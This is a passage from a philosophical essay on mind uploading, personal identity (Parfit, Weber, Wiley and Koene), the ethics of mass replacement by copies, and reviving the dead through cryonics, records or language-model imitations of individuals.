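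The first step of the argument compares scan-and-copy with instant replacement. The obvious difference is distance, since scan-and-copy might put the new brain across the room or in another city. But in instant replacement, too, the centre of each device is perhaps 10 to 100 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) from the centre of the neuron it replaces. If distance mattered, there would have to be a cut-off at which a new person suddenly appeared, or a range of distances over which the result was partly Oskar and partly somebody else. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd, especially as the finished brain would be the same at any distance. They also suspect that a shift of microns seems more acceptable to us than one of metres only because of our own size.

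The second step compares instant with gradual replacement in the same way, this time looking at speed. Wiley and Koene point out that even the "slow" method would be quick. The devices would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second to finish in 100 days, or a million every second to finish in one day. If speed mattered, there would again have to be either a speed above which people die or a range of speeds at which they partly survive, and nobody could ever detect either one. So Wiley and Koene say the simpler theory is that speed makes no difference.

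The third step combines these results. Scan-and-copy is equivalent to instant replacement, which is equivalent to gradual replacement, so for scan-and-copy and gradual replacement, either both preserve the person or neither does.

This looks like the old puzzle about the heap of sand. Removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain is still a heap. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone knows a large pile and a single grain are different, and the only mystery is where the change happens. With uploading, people disagree about whether the two ends differ at all. That is a fair reply, but it only shows that the ends might be the same. Someone who has a separate reason to think they differ, as Olson does, can treat the case just like the heap.

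Their point about cut-offs is much stronger than their argument about distance. They add up the tiny displacements of all the neurons, get a total of hundreds or thousands of kilometres, and ask what difference a few metres across a room could make after that. But if everyone in a stadium of 50,000 shuffles one metre to the left, the crowd has moved one metre, not fifty kilometres.

The two methods end with exactly similar brains, but this also matters less than they suggest. Whether something is the *same* thing as before usually depends on how it came about as well as what it is like now.

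### Old parts and new parts

Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, a 2025 reply to Wiley and Koene's paper in the same journal, argues that it is reasonable to expect to survive gradual replacement but not scanning. Olson had doubted that anyone held this combination of views.

Weber disputes the inference from gradual to instant replacement, arguing that speed matters for trees and cars. A tree that grows new leaves every spring is the same tree, but if something destroyed all its cells and instantly put new ones in their place, we would say it was a new tree. Similarly, a garage that changes a few parts gives you back your car, but one that throws away every part and builds the same model from new ones gives you a different car.

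According to Weber, the speed of replacement matters only because gradual replacement usually gives new parts time to work alongside the old ones and become part of the thing. They can then help cause the thing's later states. A persisting thing mostly causes its own later states, which philosophers call immanent causation. A table, for example, is brown today because it was brown yesterday. Olson's case against uploading also relies on immanent causation.

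Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If one part is replaced per unit, there are 3 new parts at any time once the process is under way, so old parts produce 97% of the next state. That share falls to 85% at five parts per unit and 70% at ten. In general, it is 100 − 3*r* per cent for a rate of *r* parts per unit, as long as *r* is no more than 33. If all 100 parts are replaced at once, it is zero.

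So in Oskar's case, slow replacement would turn his brain into a silicon one, while instant replacement and scan-and-copy would each destroy his brain and supply another. Many psychological theorists believe that people survive only as long as the hardware that supports their minds. If they are right, Oskar would survive slow replacement but die in the other two procedures.

Weber has to accept either a sharp boundary somewhere between fast and slow replacement or a range of cases in which it is indeterminate whether the person survives. He says we already have to accept this for trees and cars, and that it would be surprising if people were the exception. Indeterminate survival may seem impossible only because we try to imagine it from the inside, and nobody can imagine a borderline case of having an experience.

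This is a good answer to the claim that the two methods must be equivalent, but the details are less secure. The three units of time are invented, and it isn't clear what a part has to do to become an old one. Weber says the devices in instant replacement are new because they played no active role before the switch. But if each device had shared its neuron's work for a month beforehand, the devices would already be old parts by Weber's standard, and the switch would only remove the rest of the old brain. An instant replacement of that kind might preserve Oskar just as well as a slow one. On this account, his survival depends on whether the new parts have worked together with the old ones, and a surgeon could arrange that for a final switch of almost any speed.

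The argument is also weak against the view that any reliable cause is good enough. Someone who holds that view can agree about trees and cars but deny that people persist in the same way. Weber claims to have shown only that preferring gradual replacement isn't irrational, not that gradual replacement is safe.

Animalists can partly agree with Weber. If surgeons replace Oskar's brain and leave the rest of his body alive, the operation may be like giving him an artificial heart, and he may survive it. But he still has a body that ages, and much of the attraction of uploading was escaping that. If the devices instead send the brain's processing to a distant computer, the organism stays behind, just as it does with a scan. So on this view, gradual replacement may be safe as long as Oskar doesn't try to leave his body behind.

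### Both or neither

Suppose Oskar's daughter assigns a probability of 0.4 to surviving the scanner, as before, and 0.8 to surviving gradual replacement. If Wiley and Koene convince her that the two methods succeed or fail together, she has to make the numbers equal. She could raise the first to 0.8, lower the second to 0.4, or settle on something in between, and their argument gives her no reason to prefer any of these. Someone who is sure that the scanner kills people and accepts the argument should become sure that gradual replacement kills them too, which is roughly what Corabi and Schneider already believe.

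Wiley and Koene admit this, but they argue for the hopeful conclusion on separate grounds. They observe, in effect, that new matter keeps passing through our bodies without ending us, and that a song is the same song on every recording. The first point supports gradual replacement but not scanning, and the second helps only if people are like songs in this respect. They also think a replacement procedure could leave the original neurons unharmed while it built the new brain, so even the gradual method might produce duplicates.

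If Weber is right, she can keep both of her numbers. Either way, she has no reason to rate gradual replacement below the scanner, provided that both would work equally well. If Oskar would survive as a copy according to a theory, he should also survive slow replacement according to that theory. He might also survive replacement according to a few of the theories that rule out surviving the scanner, if the surgeons went slowly enough. Gradual replacement therefore gives him a better chance of survival, though that chance could still be low.

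## Whether it matters if the upload is someone else

The argument against mass uploading assumes that Oskar loses a great deal if the upload is somebody else. But Derek Parfit, who wrote the story of the traveller to Mars, thought that a person could fail to survive and still have nearly everything that makes survival worth wanting. If he was right, a society could upload everyone in the mistaken belief that they would survive, and still lose very little.

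### Two descriptions of one event

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit imagines a series of operations in which surgeons replace different proportions of his cells, all at once, with exact duplicates. If they replace none, the patient who wakes up is Parfit. If they replace them all, many people would say that the patient is only a replica. If there is always a right answer about whether the patient is Parfit, even when surgeons replace 30%, 50% or 70% of the cells, then at some point in the series replacing a few more cells makes the patient someone else. Nobody could find that point by experiment, because the patient would claim to be Parfit every time.

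Oskar's daughter had the same trouble with the upload's testimony, and thought it meant there was a fact about her father she couldn't discover. Parfit concludes that there is no such fact. In his view, which he calls Reductionism, a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events. Someone who knows where every tree on a hill stands learns nothing more about the hill when told that the trees form a copse. In the same way, someone who knows everything about the scan, and about how the upload's mind derives from Oskar's, already knows everything that happened. "He is Oskar" and "he is somebody new" are two descriptions of the same event, so the daughter's 0.4 and 0.6 are not the probabilities of two different outcomes.

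Parfit compares two questions about pain. A patient who asks whether a treatment will hurt wants to know what will happen. A passenger who knows he will be seasick on the Channel, but wonders whether seasickness counts as pain, is asking only about the word "pain". Parfit thinks that once we know the other facts, "Will that person be me?" is like the passenger's question.

This wouldn't make every worry about uploading merely verbal. Parfit thinks it is a real question whether a strange creature is in pain or feels nothing, so he would presumably say the same about whether an upload is conscious. He also accepts that souls, if they existed, could make a real difference to who wakes up, but sees no good evidence for them.

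An animalist can reply that Oskar's case isn't borderline, since a machine cut his organism into slices. Parfit therefore needs an argument that identity is unimportant even when it's clear whether someone is the same person.

### Half a brain each

His best-known argument starts from the operation that transplants the two halves of a brain into separate skulls. Suppose surgeons destroy one half of Parfit's brain and successfully transplant the other. If people can survive a brain transplant and the loss of half a brain, he survives this. Now suppose surgeons successfully transplant both halves, and two people wake up, each just like him. As with the uploads in Tampere and Porto, he can't be both of them, and nothing could make him one rather than the other.

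Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, summarises the argument that follows:

1. The two people who wake up can't both be me.
2. Each of them would still give me everything that matters.
3. Therefore, identity cannot be what matters.

"What matters" means the relation to a future person that gives you a reason to care about that person as you care about yourself. The patient who receives the left half of Parfit's brain has the same piece of brain and the same memories whether or not the right half also survives. If that patient gives Parfit everything that matters when the surgeons destroy the right half, it is hard to see how saving the right half could take any of it away. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Identity Is Not What Matters* (2005), you would also gain nothing important if the second patient came into being three minutes after the first, so that the first was briefly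 you.

One might still object that Parfit is missing, and that this matters. He replies with a story about a community where children always come in twins, and everyone thinks it vital to have a twin because a child who loses one suffers psychological damage. Then some parents have triplets. Strictly speaking, none of these children has a twin, but it would be silly for their parents to grieve, because having a sibling is what protected children, and each triplet has two. Parfit thinks people make a similar mistake when they care about identity.

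Parfit thinks Relation R is what matters, which Uzquiano, in *What Matters in Survival*, defines as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. Unlike identity, connectedness comes in degrees. An upload that started next week might be much more strongly connected to Oskar as he is now than he would be at ninety.

### Defending identity

David Lewis proposed that two people shared Oskar's chair before the double upload, partly to keep identity important. If each of them survives, neither seems to have to choose between surviving and having what matters. But Parfit questioned whether this works. Before the division, the stage that the two men share is psychologically connected to both the later life in Tampere and the one in Porto. So the man bound for Tampere is related in the way that matters to the man bound for Porto, although Lewis counts them as different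 people.

According to Parfit, Mark Johnston agreed that each transplant patient would give Parfit what matters. But Johnston thought it was indeterminate whether either patient was Parfit, and held that only a case where identity was definitely absent could show that identity isn't what matters. Parfit asks why, if it would be terrible to be definitely dead, it should be perfectly all right not to be definitely alive. This is a good answer because Johnston had already granted that nothing important was missing.

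Johnston also claimed that cases of division have no implications for what we should value in the actual world. *Johnston on fission* (2004) argues that, even if this is true, it isn't true for the reasons he gives. The claim would be less reassuring if uploading existed, because a technician could then divide someone by running a file twice.

Peter Unger would deny the second step, because he thinks division brings a "loss of focus". In Oskar's case, both uploads want to go home to the same daughter, and each has to share her with a man who has an equal claim to be her father. This is a loss, but a much smaller one than death. If division is only somewhat worse than ordinary survival, most of what matters can still be present without identity.

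### From half a brain to no brain

Even if Parfit's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that Oskar should be content to be uploaded. Each transplant patient has half of the original brain, while the upload has none of it. Parfit acknowledges that the division case neither requires nor supports his further view that psychological continuity could have any cause. Someone can accept the argument and still think it matters greatly that enough of the brain continues to exist.

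Unger goes further and, according to Parfit, holds that all that matters is for enough of a person's brain to continue to support minimal psychological functioning. On this view, uploading Oskar would not preserve what matters, because it would keep his memories and jokes, which aren't essential, but not his brain.

Otsuka (2017) agrees with Parfit that it can be rational to anticipate experiences that somebody else will have. Someone might accept this in the case of a division, where the original turns into two other people, but reject it in the case of a scan, where one person stops existing and another comes into existence.

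Parfit's comparison with artificial eyes is one argument for accepting any cause. He also compares two treatments for a patient whose brain cells all have a fatal defect. In the first, surgeons perform a hundred operations, each replacing a hundredth of the brain with healthy replicas of the cells. In the second, they remove the whole brain before putting in all the replicas. The patient ends up with the same new cells either way. If survival requires the same brain, he survives the first treatment, as a ship survives the gradual replacement of its planks, but dies in the second. Parfit thinks that removing all the cells before inserting any replicas couldn't matter so much in itself, and concludes that it wouldn't matter if the patient ceased to exist in the second treatment.

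Parfit calls this an Argument from Below. He claims that if one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can be important. Johnston replied with an Argument from Above, in which trivial facts can become important because of the larger fact they make up. On this view, the surgeons' timetable might matter because only one timetable keeps the patient alive.

Against this, Parfit imagines somebody who is alive, with a heart that is still beating, but who will never be conscious again. If there is nothing good about the heartbeat itself, Parfit thinks it would be irrational to want it to continue just because it makes the word "alive" apply, since that would treat language as more important than reality.

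Johnston objects that an Argument from Below proves too much. If everything consists in the movements of particles, and no such movement matters in itself, the argument implies that nothing matters. Parfit answers that he has in mind a closer relation, like the one between some trees and a copse. Anyone who knew about the trees and understood the word "copse" could work out that there was a copse, but nobody could work out everything important about a person just from the movements of particles and an understanding of our concepts.

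This answers the charge of nihilism, but Johnston's principle still seems right in some cases. A promise to look after a dying friend's dog consists in a few words spoken in a certain setting. The words are only sounds, and they matter because they make a promise. Parfit could reply that the underlying facts also include the speaker's intention and the friend's trust, which do matter. But then someone who thinks the brain's continued existence matters can likewise consider all the facts about it together, instead of just the order of two steps in an operation. Anyone who agrees with Weber that new parts must work alongside old ones will also say that much more than the order has changed.

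The argument that identity isn't what matters is therefore stronger than the argument that psychological continuity matters whatever its cause, and a Parfitian defence of uploading needs both.

### What Oskar would be signing up for

In his later work, Parfit accepted a theory of identity that implies Oskar dies in the scanner. As Olson (2015) quotes it, the theory requires psychological continuity to have its normal cause, enough of the same brain. Parfit would tell Oskar that the upload won't be him and that this shouldn't trouble him much. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit says that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival.

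Parfit (1987) thinks that even someone who has met his replacement should regard being replaced as about as good as surviving. In one version of his Mars story, the scanner leaves the traveller on Earth, where he will die of a heart attack within days, while his replica can expect another forty years. The replica tells him not to worry and promises to look after his children and write the book he had planned. Their friends may never know the difference.

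Many people in Oskar's place would be grateful about the children and still terrified. Parfit offers an explanation in *The Unimportance of Identity*. He admits that he wouldn't look forward to his replica's life as he looks forward to his own, but he suspects that this special anticipation has no real basis even in ordinary life, because it depends on an illusion about what a person is. On this view, "about as good as ordinary survival" is less encouraging than it sounds. Parfit could tell Oskar, who hopes to hear a piano next week, that it would be nearly as good if the upload heard it instead, but partly because hearing it himself would have been less special than he thought.

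Oskar can't take the same comfort from Unger's view. If he needs his brain, he loses everything that matters when he is scanned, and he should refuse unless he has very little life left or wants the upload for somebody else's sake. On Johnston's view, more depends on which theory of identity is true. If it is indeterminate whether the upload is Oskar, he might reasonably care about its future much as he does about his own. If animalism is true, he is definitely dead, and Johnston's concession about divided brains doesn't help him.

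### Eight billion copies by morning

Whether Oskar has a selfish reason to fear the scanner is a separate question from whether anyone may put him in it. Parfit thought his conclusion should also make morality give less weight to the separateness of persons, roughly the idea that one person's gain doesn't simply cancel another's loss. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer 2020) denies that this follows. In a similar dispute, Jacob Ross argues that everyday ethics can't accommodate cases of division without giving up some of its basic intuitions. Noonan's *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics* rejects this claim.

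Suppose that one night, without warning, a machine painlessly scans and destroys the brains of all eight billion people on Earth. Suppose also that each person is replaced by an accurate, conscious copy who is a new person. The copies wake up the next morning in a virtual world that looks just like the old one. They are contented and suspect nothing.

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) describes the Total View, on which the better of two outcomes is always the one with more total value, so people count as "containers" of value. If the 8 billion originals had an average of forty good years left, the world lost 320 billion good years that night. On this view, copies with forty good years each would make up the whole loss and leave the world no worse, and copies with forty-one would leave it better by eight billion good years.

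On the Total View, killing isn't good in itself. A machine that copied everyone and left the originals alone would have produced 640 billion good years. Replacement looks attractive only when there isn't room for both originals and copies, or when the copies would make better use of the resources. The philosopher Derek Shiller similarly argues that if artificial intelligences would live much better lives than we do, we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them.

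The present population counts for even less when the possible future is very large. Torres reports an estimate by longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, that the universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. An extra one-in-a-billion chance of such a future would be worth 10⁴⁹ expected lives. Eight billion deaths would be negligible by comparison, even if everyone agreed that uploading killed people.

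Most people would object that the sum leaves out the victims. Each original lost forty years of life. The copy's forty years don't compensate the original, because they belong to someone else, who would have lost nothing by never existing. A man who kills his brother and then has an equally happy child hasn't made up for the killing. On this view, eight billion people died that night, each death wronged the person who died, and the copies' happiness doesn't make any of those deaths less bad.

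An Epicurean would disagree, because Epicurus held that death is nothing to the dead, who no longer exist to suffer from it. On this view, the machine harmed nobody, since it caused no pain or fear. But the same reasoning implies that painlessly murdering a hermit in his sleep does him no harm, which is a good reason to doubt it. People could also have a right not to be killed that doesn't depend on whether death harms them.

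If Parfit is right that psychological continuity is what matters, whatever its cause, the killing lacks most of what normally makes killing bad, because every original has a successor who will bring up the children and finish the half-written book. But the machine still acted without permission. It would be wrong to move a sleeping family to another country, even to a nicer house, and what the machine did was at least as high-handed.

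### Extinction with successors

Torres separates the process of going extinct from the later condition of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in the process. Torres holds such a view, with some qualifications. If a painless death can harm the person who dies, this view implies that the overnight replacement was an immense tragedy and that having successors doesn't make it less of one.

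On "further-loss" views, extinction is also bad because of what could have come afterwards. Torres quotes Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, who wrote that the worst thing about extinction is that there would be no future generations. But in the overnight case most of these further losses never happen, because the copies can make new minds, finish our science and go on performing our plays.

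Some definitions imply that there was no extinction either. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for example, use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Torres observes that if a superintelligence of that kind killed and replaced us, the deaths could still make this a horrible catastrophe, though one more like genocide than the murder of everyone. The same would be true if uploading killed people and replaced them with copies.

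Even people who think human extinction would be desirable have reasons to condemn the machine. David Benatar accepts extinction only if it happens because people choose to have no more children, not because they are killed. He also thinks coming into existence is always a harm, so creating eight billion copies would be a second wrong.

Replacing everyone with copies would also destroy particular people whom others value, a loss that is easy to miss. Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, suggests that valuing something involves wanting it to last. His examples include singing, friendship and hilarious jokes, all of which the copies would keep going. But Oskar's daughter wants her own father to live, and she wouldn't accept an equally good father as a replacement. After the overnight replacement, the copies remember all eight billion originals but think those people are still alive, so no one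 will ever want them back or mourn them.

### Whether human bodies matter

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns thinks something would be lost even if the copies could do everything we can. She tests definitions of humanity against cases in which *Homo sapiens* survives. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps a single couple, who can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, and in a third, everyone's life is wretched. She thinks humanity has ended in all three, so humanity must involve more than the survival of the species.

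If humanity consisted only of abilities, culture and flourishing, uploads could carry it on. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord accept something like this. Finneron-Burns instead defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so replacement by uploads would end it. She adds that the continuation of intelligent life without humans would be no better than human extinction. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, she argues that it can matter to us whether humans or robots have these capacities, because we feel kinship with our own kind, even if it does not matter from the point of view of the cosmos.

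Sauchelli objects that this kinship should guide practical choices, such as which policies to adopt, only if there is a strong enough reason for it to matter to us, and that Finneron-Burns doesn't give one. The objection is fair, because people have often felt a special kinship with their own race, and that didn't justify treating others worse. Finneron-Burns could answer that we don't need a deeper reason to favour our families. But families usually share a history as well as a biology, and an upload who remembers growing up with you may seem more like family than a stranger with a human body.

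Her conclusion is also stronger than her argument supports. A preference for human bodies could make a world of contented uploads worse than a world of contented humans, but it doesn't follow that the uploads' world is no better than one with no intelligent life.

By her definition, humanity would have ended even if everyone woke up in the computer as themselves. The table shows what each view implies about the overnight replacement.

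| View | Lost if the copies are new people | Lost if the copies are the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Total View | Nothing, if their lives are at least as good | Nothing, on the same condition |
| Killing wrongs the person killed | Eight billion people and the years they had left | No lives, but nobody agreed to the move |
| Epicurean view of death | Nothing, for those who died | Nothing |
| Parfit, if any cause will do | Little that matters | The same, because only the description differs |
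| Torres's equivalence view | Eight billion lives, if a painless death is a harm | Nothing, since nobody died |
| Further-loss views | Those lives, but not the future | Nothing, if the copies can carry on what we value |
| Finneron-Burns | Humanity, as well as the people | Humanity |

A real transition would probably take decades and involve volunteers. That ought to matter a great deal on an equivalence view, because extinction needn't be bad at all if it involves no suffering and nobody dies early against their will. Torres gives the example of everyone freely deciding not to have children. But someone who uploads at forty because he expects to wake up in the computer isn't choosing extinction in that way. If his theory of identity is false, he dies without having consented to it, even though he consented to the scan.

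## Bringing back the dead from preserved brains or records

Oskar was alive when he went into the scanner, so he could lose the rest of his life to a mistaken theory of identity. Suppose his wife, Helmi, died in 1996 and left forty letters, a recipe book and a few holiday videos. A future laboratory that tried to rebuild her from these couldn't kill her, but it might make somebody else. That could happen even if an accurate copy of a person is the same person, because she never wrote down most of what she knew and felt.

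In *Classification of Approaches to Technological Resurrection*, Turchin and Chernyakov try to list every way of reviving the dead that doesn't contradict present science. (Turchin also argued with Wiley about asking the identity question backwards, and Maxim Chernyakov belongs to the Russian Transhumanist Movement.) They start with the methods that need the least new technology. These also tend to preserve the most information about the dead person, while the last methods listed preserve almost none.

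### A brain in storage

Cryonics organisations cool a body, or just the head, to about −196 °C once a doctor has declared the person dead. They hope that future medicine can revive the person, but nobody has yet revived a cryonics patient. According to Perry's *Contrastive Underdetermination Resolution, with Application to Cryonics Revival*, the first patient went into storage under controlled conditions in 1967.

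Cold storage almost stops decay, but ice crystals damage cell membranes. Staff therefore pump in chemicals that make the water set like glass, though the chemicals can be toxic to cells. The alternative is to fix the brain chemically, as laboratories do before slicing one for a scan. By 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation had awarded a prize for a method that combines fixation with cold storage, and the start-up Nectome planned to offer something similar for about $10,000.

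A poorly preserved brain may hold no useful information about the person. Scientists cut Lenin's brain into some 34,000 slices, which are probably still in Moscow. Turchin and Chernyakov suspect, however, that the chemicals in old specimens like these damaged the synapses. Cryonics supporters say that a person is beyond rescue only after *information-theoretic death*, when the information that made up their personality is permanently lost. Nobody knows how soon after the heart stops this happens.

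If enough survives, microscopic machines might repair the brain cell by cell and then warm it up, or a laboratory might scan it and run an emulation. Someone who thinks a person survives only if the same brain does can accept the repair but not the scan, which is destructive scan-and-copy after a longer wait. Turchin and Chernyakov thought the first upload might appear around 2030 if AI developed very quickly. That looks far too early, since less than a millionth of a human brain had been mapped by 2025.

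On most theories, a gap of two centuries is no more serious than Oskar's gap of a week, because what matters is whether people can survive a gap at all. An animalist might accept a long pause too, since a human embryo stored for 24 years grew into a healthy baby. But a frozen brain is much more badly damaged than a frozen embryo, and the more of it the machines have to replace, the more the repaired patient resembles a copy.

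Perry accepts that no observation could show whether a copy is the patient. He proposes choosing between the rival theories by the consequences of believing them, and he chooses the theory that people survive as copies. But those consequences depend partly on whether the theory is true. If copies are new people, believing it would lead patients to agree to a procedure that leaves them dead.

### What forty letters leave out

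When nobody has preserved a person's brain, there may still be records. Turchin (2018), in *Digital Immortality*, describes a plan he calls indirect mind uploading, in which people collect as much information about themselves as they can so that a superintelligent AI can one day work out what kind of mind must have produced it. He recommends constant recording, along with memoirs, psychological tests, drawings and a DNA sample. The best facts predict a person's behaviour, distinguish them from other people and matter to them. For example, setting an alarm for 12:01 every day is predictive and unusual, but it has almost nothing to do with who someone is.

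Mathematicians call this an inverse problem. It is easy to guess that the numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 follow the rule *f*(*x*) = *x*², because the rule is much simpler than the data. But a person's brain is far more complex than the data they produce. Turchin estimates that describing a brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 10¹⁶ bytes. Everything a person says and does in seventy years comes to about 2 × 10¹² bytes, 5,000 times less.

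Anders Sandberg's *How many persons can there be* (2012) estimates how much information it would take to pick one person out of all the possible ones. It assumes a brain has 10¹¹ neurons, which make about 0.5 × 10²² pairs, and 10¹⁵ synapses distributed among them. That allows roughly 10 to the power of 7 × 10¹⁵ different brains, and specifying one of them takes 23 petabits (a petabit is 10¹⁵ bits). Counting any two brains that share 90% of their connections as the same person only lowers the figure to 20 petabits. If people reveal 10,000 bits of relevant information per second through what they do, collecting 20 petabits would take more than 63,000 years.

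By Sandberg's method, the task would still take about 10 petabits, or more than 30,000 years, even if half the connections could differ. But his count is probably too high, because it includes every possible wiring, and nearly all of those could not occur in a human brain. It also measures what it takes to recover someone's wiring, though two brains with different wiring might hold much the same memories and character.

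Turchin therefore tries to reconstruct the mind rather than the brain's wiring. He puts conscious memory at about one gigabyte, most of it junk, and thinks ten megabytes of well-chosen facts might be enough. Somebody could dictate that much, about 10,000 pages, in a hundred exhausting days. It is some 250 million times less than Sandberg's 20 petabits, so the two men must have very different ideas of what has to be recovered. An AI with Turchin's file might predict very well what Helmi would say at dinner. But if the smell of tar always reminded her of her father's boat, and she never mentioned it or acted on it, even a very intelligent AI couldn't recover that association, because it left no trace.

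Turchin gives the plan a starting probability of 1 in 64. He lists six conditions, including that a superintelligence will exist and will choose to revive people, and gives each a probability of one half. The estimate is weak because it depends on how many conditions he lists, and twelve would have produced 1 in 4,096. He thinks the real chance is higher than 1 in 64.

### Language models that imitate one person

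Rough versions of this already exist. Turchin and Sitelew (2024), in *Sideloading*, describe how Turchin made a model of himself by giving a large language model a very long prompt. They took the word "sideloading" from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a dying man helps make and correct a model of himself for his son.

Turchin's prompt begins with about thirty rules for impersonating a person. It then has a file of key facts about him, about 300,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and samples of his chats to show his style. Another 800,000 tokens, mostly diaries, serve as long-term memory for models that can take in that much text. He asked the model about his schooldays, his friends and his work, and added a fact or a rule whenever it answered wrongly.

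After about a month, he estimated that it got 70% of facts right and was 20% accurate in manner. It had almost no ability to produce original insights. He judged most of the answers himself and showed samples to two friends, so these figures are subjective. They also date from 2024, and language models have improved a lot since then.

Turchin noticed that the models portrayed him as cruder and more aggressive than he is and invented vulgar memories, apparently because of stereotypes about his age and nationality. Where the model lacked information about him, it used what it had learned about people like him. This fault is likely to affect any reconstruction. He also warns that someone who spends months talking to a model of himself may start to talk like it, which would make the model look more accurate than it was.

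In a later, more independent test, *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several imitations of one volunteer from ten years of private messages. People ranked replies to the same question, including the volunteer's real one, by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Five strangers who had read a short profile often preferred an imitation to the real reply, but seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years chose the real reply most often. Training the model on the messages helped it match the volunteer's style, while letting it look up old messages helped it match the volunteer's opinions. The study had only one volunteer and used a small language model. A stronger model might also have fooled the people who knew the volunteer.

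In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), friends of one of the researchers chatted with two hidden players and had to say which was him. When a friend and a machine both pretended to be him, the judges picked the machine in 7 of 10 rounds. When he played against the machine himself, they picked him in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, both results could easily be luck. Players had to discuss set topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that nobody could simply ask what they had given him for his birthday. The test therefore mostly measured how well the machine imitated his manner, and a machine could have done well with very little information about his life.

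Tests of opinions and choices have given weaker results. Wellyanto and colleagues report that a group led by Peng ran 19 studies of models built from more than 500 survey answers per person. The models' responses had a correlation of 0.20 with the person's own, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models did only modestly better than one given no information about the individual.

Such models can look more accurate than they are. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with those of the people they were supposed to represent, and found that many models gave answers close to those of a typical person. Since most people are fairly typical, this keeps the average error low even when the models miss what distinguishes each person.

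Turchin and Sitelew call sideloading the only immortality technology that worked in 2024. Yet they say that if anyone could measure whether the result "will be me", a sideload would score lower than every other method except cloning. They hope a later AI will use sideloads as a starting point for something better.

### Running history again

Most of the dead left no preserved brain and very few records. For them, Turchin and Chernyakov suggest a *resurrection-simulation*. A superintelligence would collect DNA from human remains and simulate each person growing up in the conditions of their time. It would keep correcting the simulation to match every surviving trace, such as a parish register or a photograph. When a simulated person reached the date of their death, the superintelligence would move them to a pleasant afterlife with their relatives.

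Turchin and Chernyakov expect this to work well only for people who died recently, because uncertainty about the past grows exponentially the further back one goes. DNA doesn't solve the problem, because identical twins share their DNA but are two people. There is also a moral objection, because for Helmi's great-grandmother to remember a famine, somebody in the simulation has to starve. If simulated people are conscious, the AI would be repeating the worst events in history to give people authentic memories of them.

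Turchin and Chernyakov propose filling the remaining gaps at random. Suppose an AI knows that a dead man was called either John Smith or John Simpson, and uses an unpredictable quantum event to choose which one to create. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, both outcomes happen, in different branches of reality. If the man was Smith, he returns in half the branches, and a Simpson who never lived there appears in the other half. But there may be another world in which the man was Simpson and an AI makes the same random choice. Across both worlds, each man would then exist in the same share of branches as before, so Turchin and Chernyakov conclude that nobody is lost.

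The arithmetic is correct, but the Simpson created in this world has no causal connection to the one who lived in the other. On any theory that requires the later mind to derive from the earlier one, he is a coincidental lookalike. A pattern theorist can accept him as Simpson. But if an exact likeness is enough whatever its cause, and the universe is big enough to contain every possible person, the dead are already alive somewhere and nobody needs to revive them, though Helmi's family would still want to know where she is. Turchin and Chernyakov come close to this view when they argue that information can't be permanently destroyed, any more than the number 137 can.

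### How wrong a reconstruction can be

The two uploads in Tampere and Porto posed a problem because both were equally good copies of Oskar. A reconstruction of Helmi could fail even if the laboratory made only one, because it might be the wrong woman. Suppose the AI can work out everything about her except the answers to twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether she regretted leaving Turku. Then 2²⁰, or about a million, different women fit the evidence, and at most one of them is exactly like Helmi.

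Perhaps the copy doesn't have to be exactly like Helmi. Turchin offers two standards. On the strict one, a copy is the same person if it differs from the original by no more than a person changes during a night's sleep, about 0.1% by his estimate. On the mild one, it may differ as much as Helmi would if she forgot the past year, provided it keeps core facts such as her name, language and family, and people who knew her would recognise her. He thinks reconstruction from records could meet only the mild standard.

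Both standards are based on what living people can lose, but living people have other grounds for being considered the same person. Clive Wearing lost most of his memories but kept his body and most of his brain. A reconstruction from letters is connected to Helmi only by resembling her and being made from her letters. It is likely to have false memories as well as gaps, and clearly remembering a wedding that never took place is different from forgetting a real one.

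More basically, a person, like the forty-year-old book, can change a great deal without becoming a different one. If each night had changed a further 0.1% of Helmi, less than 3% of her would have been unchanged after ten years. A twin sister might have resembled her much more closely throughout and still been someone else. So no percentage can separate the same person from a different one, at least if people survive ordinary ageing.

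Psychological continuity theorists have a better account of this. They ask whether the reconstruction's memories and traits come from Helmi's own by a reliable route. If she wrote in a letter that she missed the sea, and the AI used that letter, then that part of the reconstruction comes from her. If the AI guesses that she regretted leaving Turku, that part doesn't, even if the guess is correct.

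However, her daughter has read the same letters and learned the same things from them, and nobody thinks that makes her Helmi. A brain scan would transmit nearly all of a person's mental life, while letters transmit a tiny part of it. A psychological theorist has to say how much is enough, or else say that it is a matter of degree. Parfit could accept the second answer and tell the family that a poor reconstruction contains a little of what matters. For an animalist, or for someone who thinks people need their original brains, even a perfect reconstruction from records would be somebody else.

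Turchin and Chernyakov also discuss a much easier goal, which they call immortality-for-others. An AI could meet it by building any mind that behaved as the dead person's relatives expected. They note that the task becomes simpler if those expectations are lost. The easiest people to bring back would then be those whom everyone has forgotten, so immortality-for-others can't be a standard for survival.

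### What a mistake would cost the dead and the living

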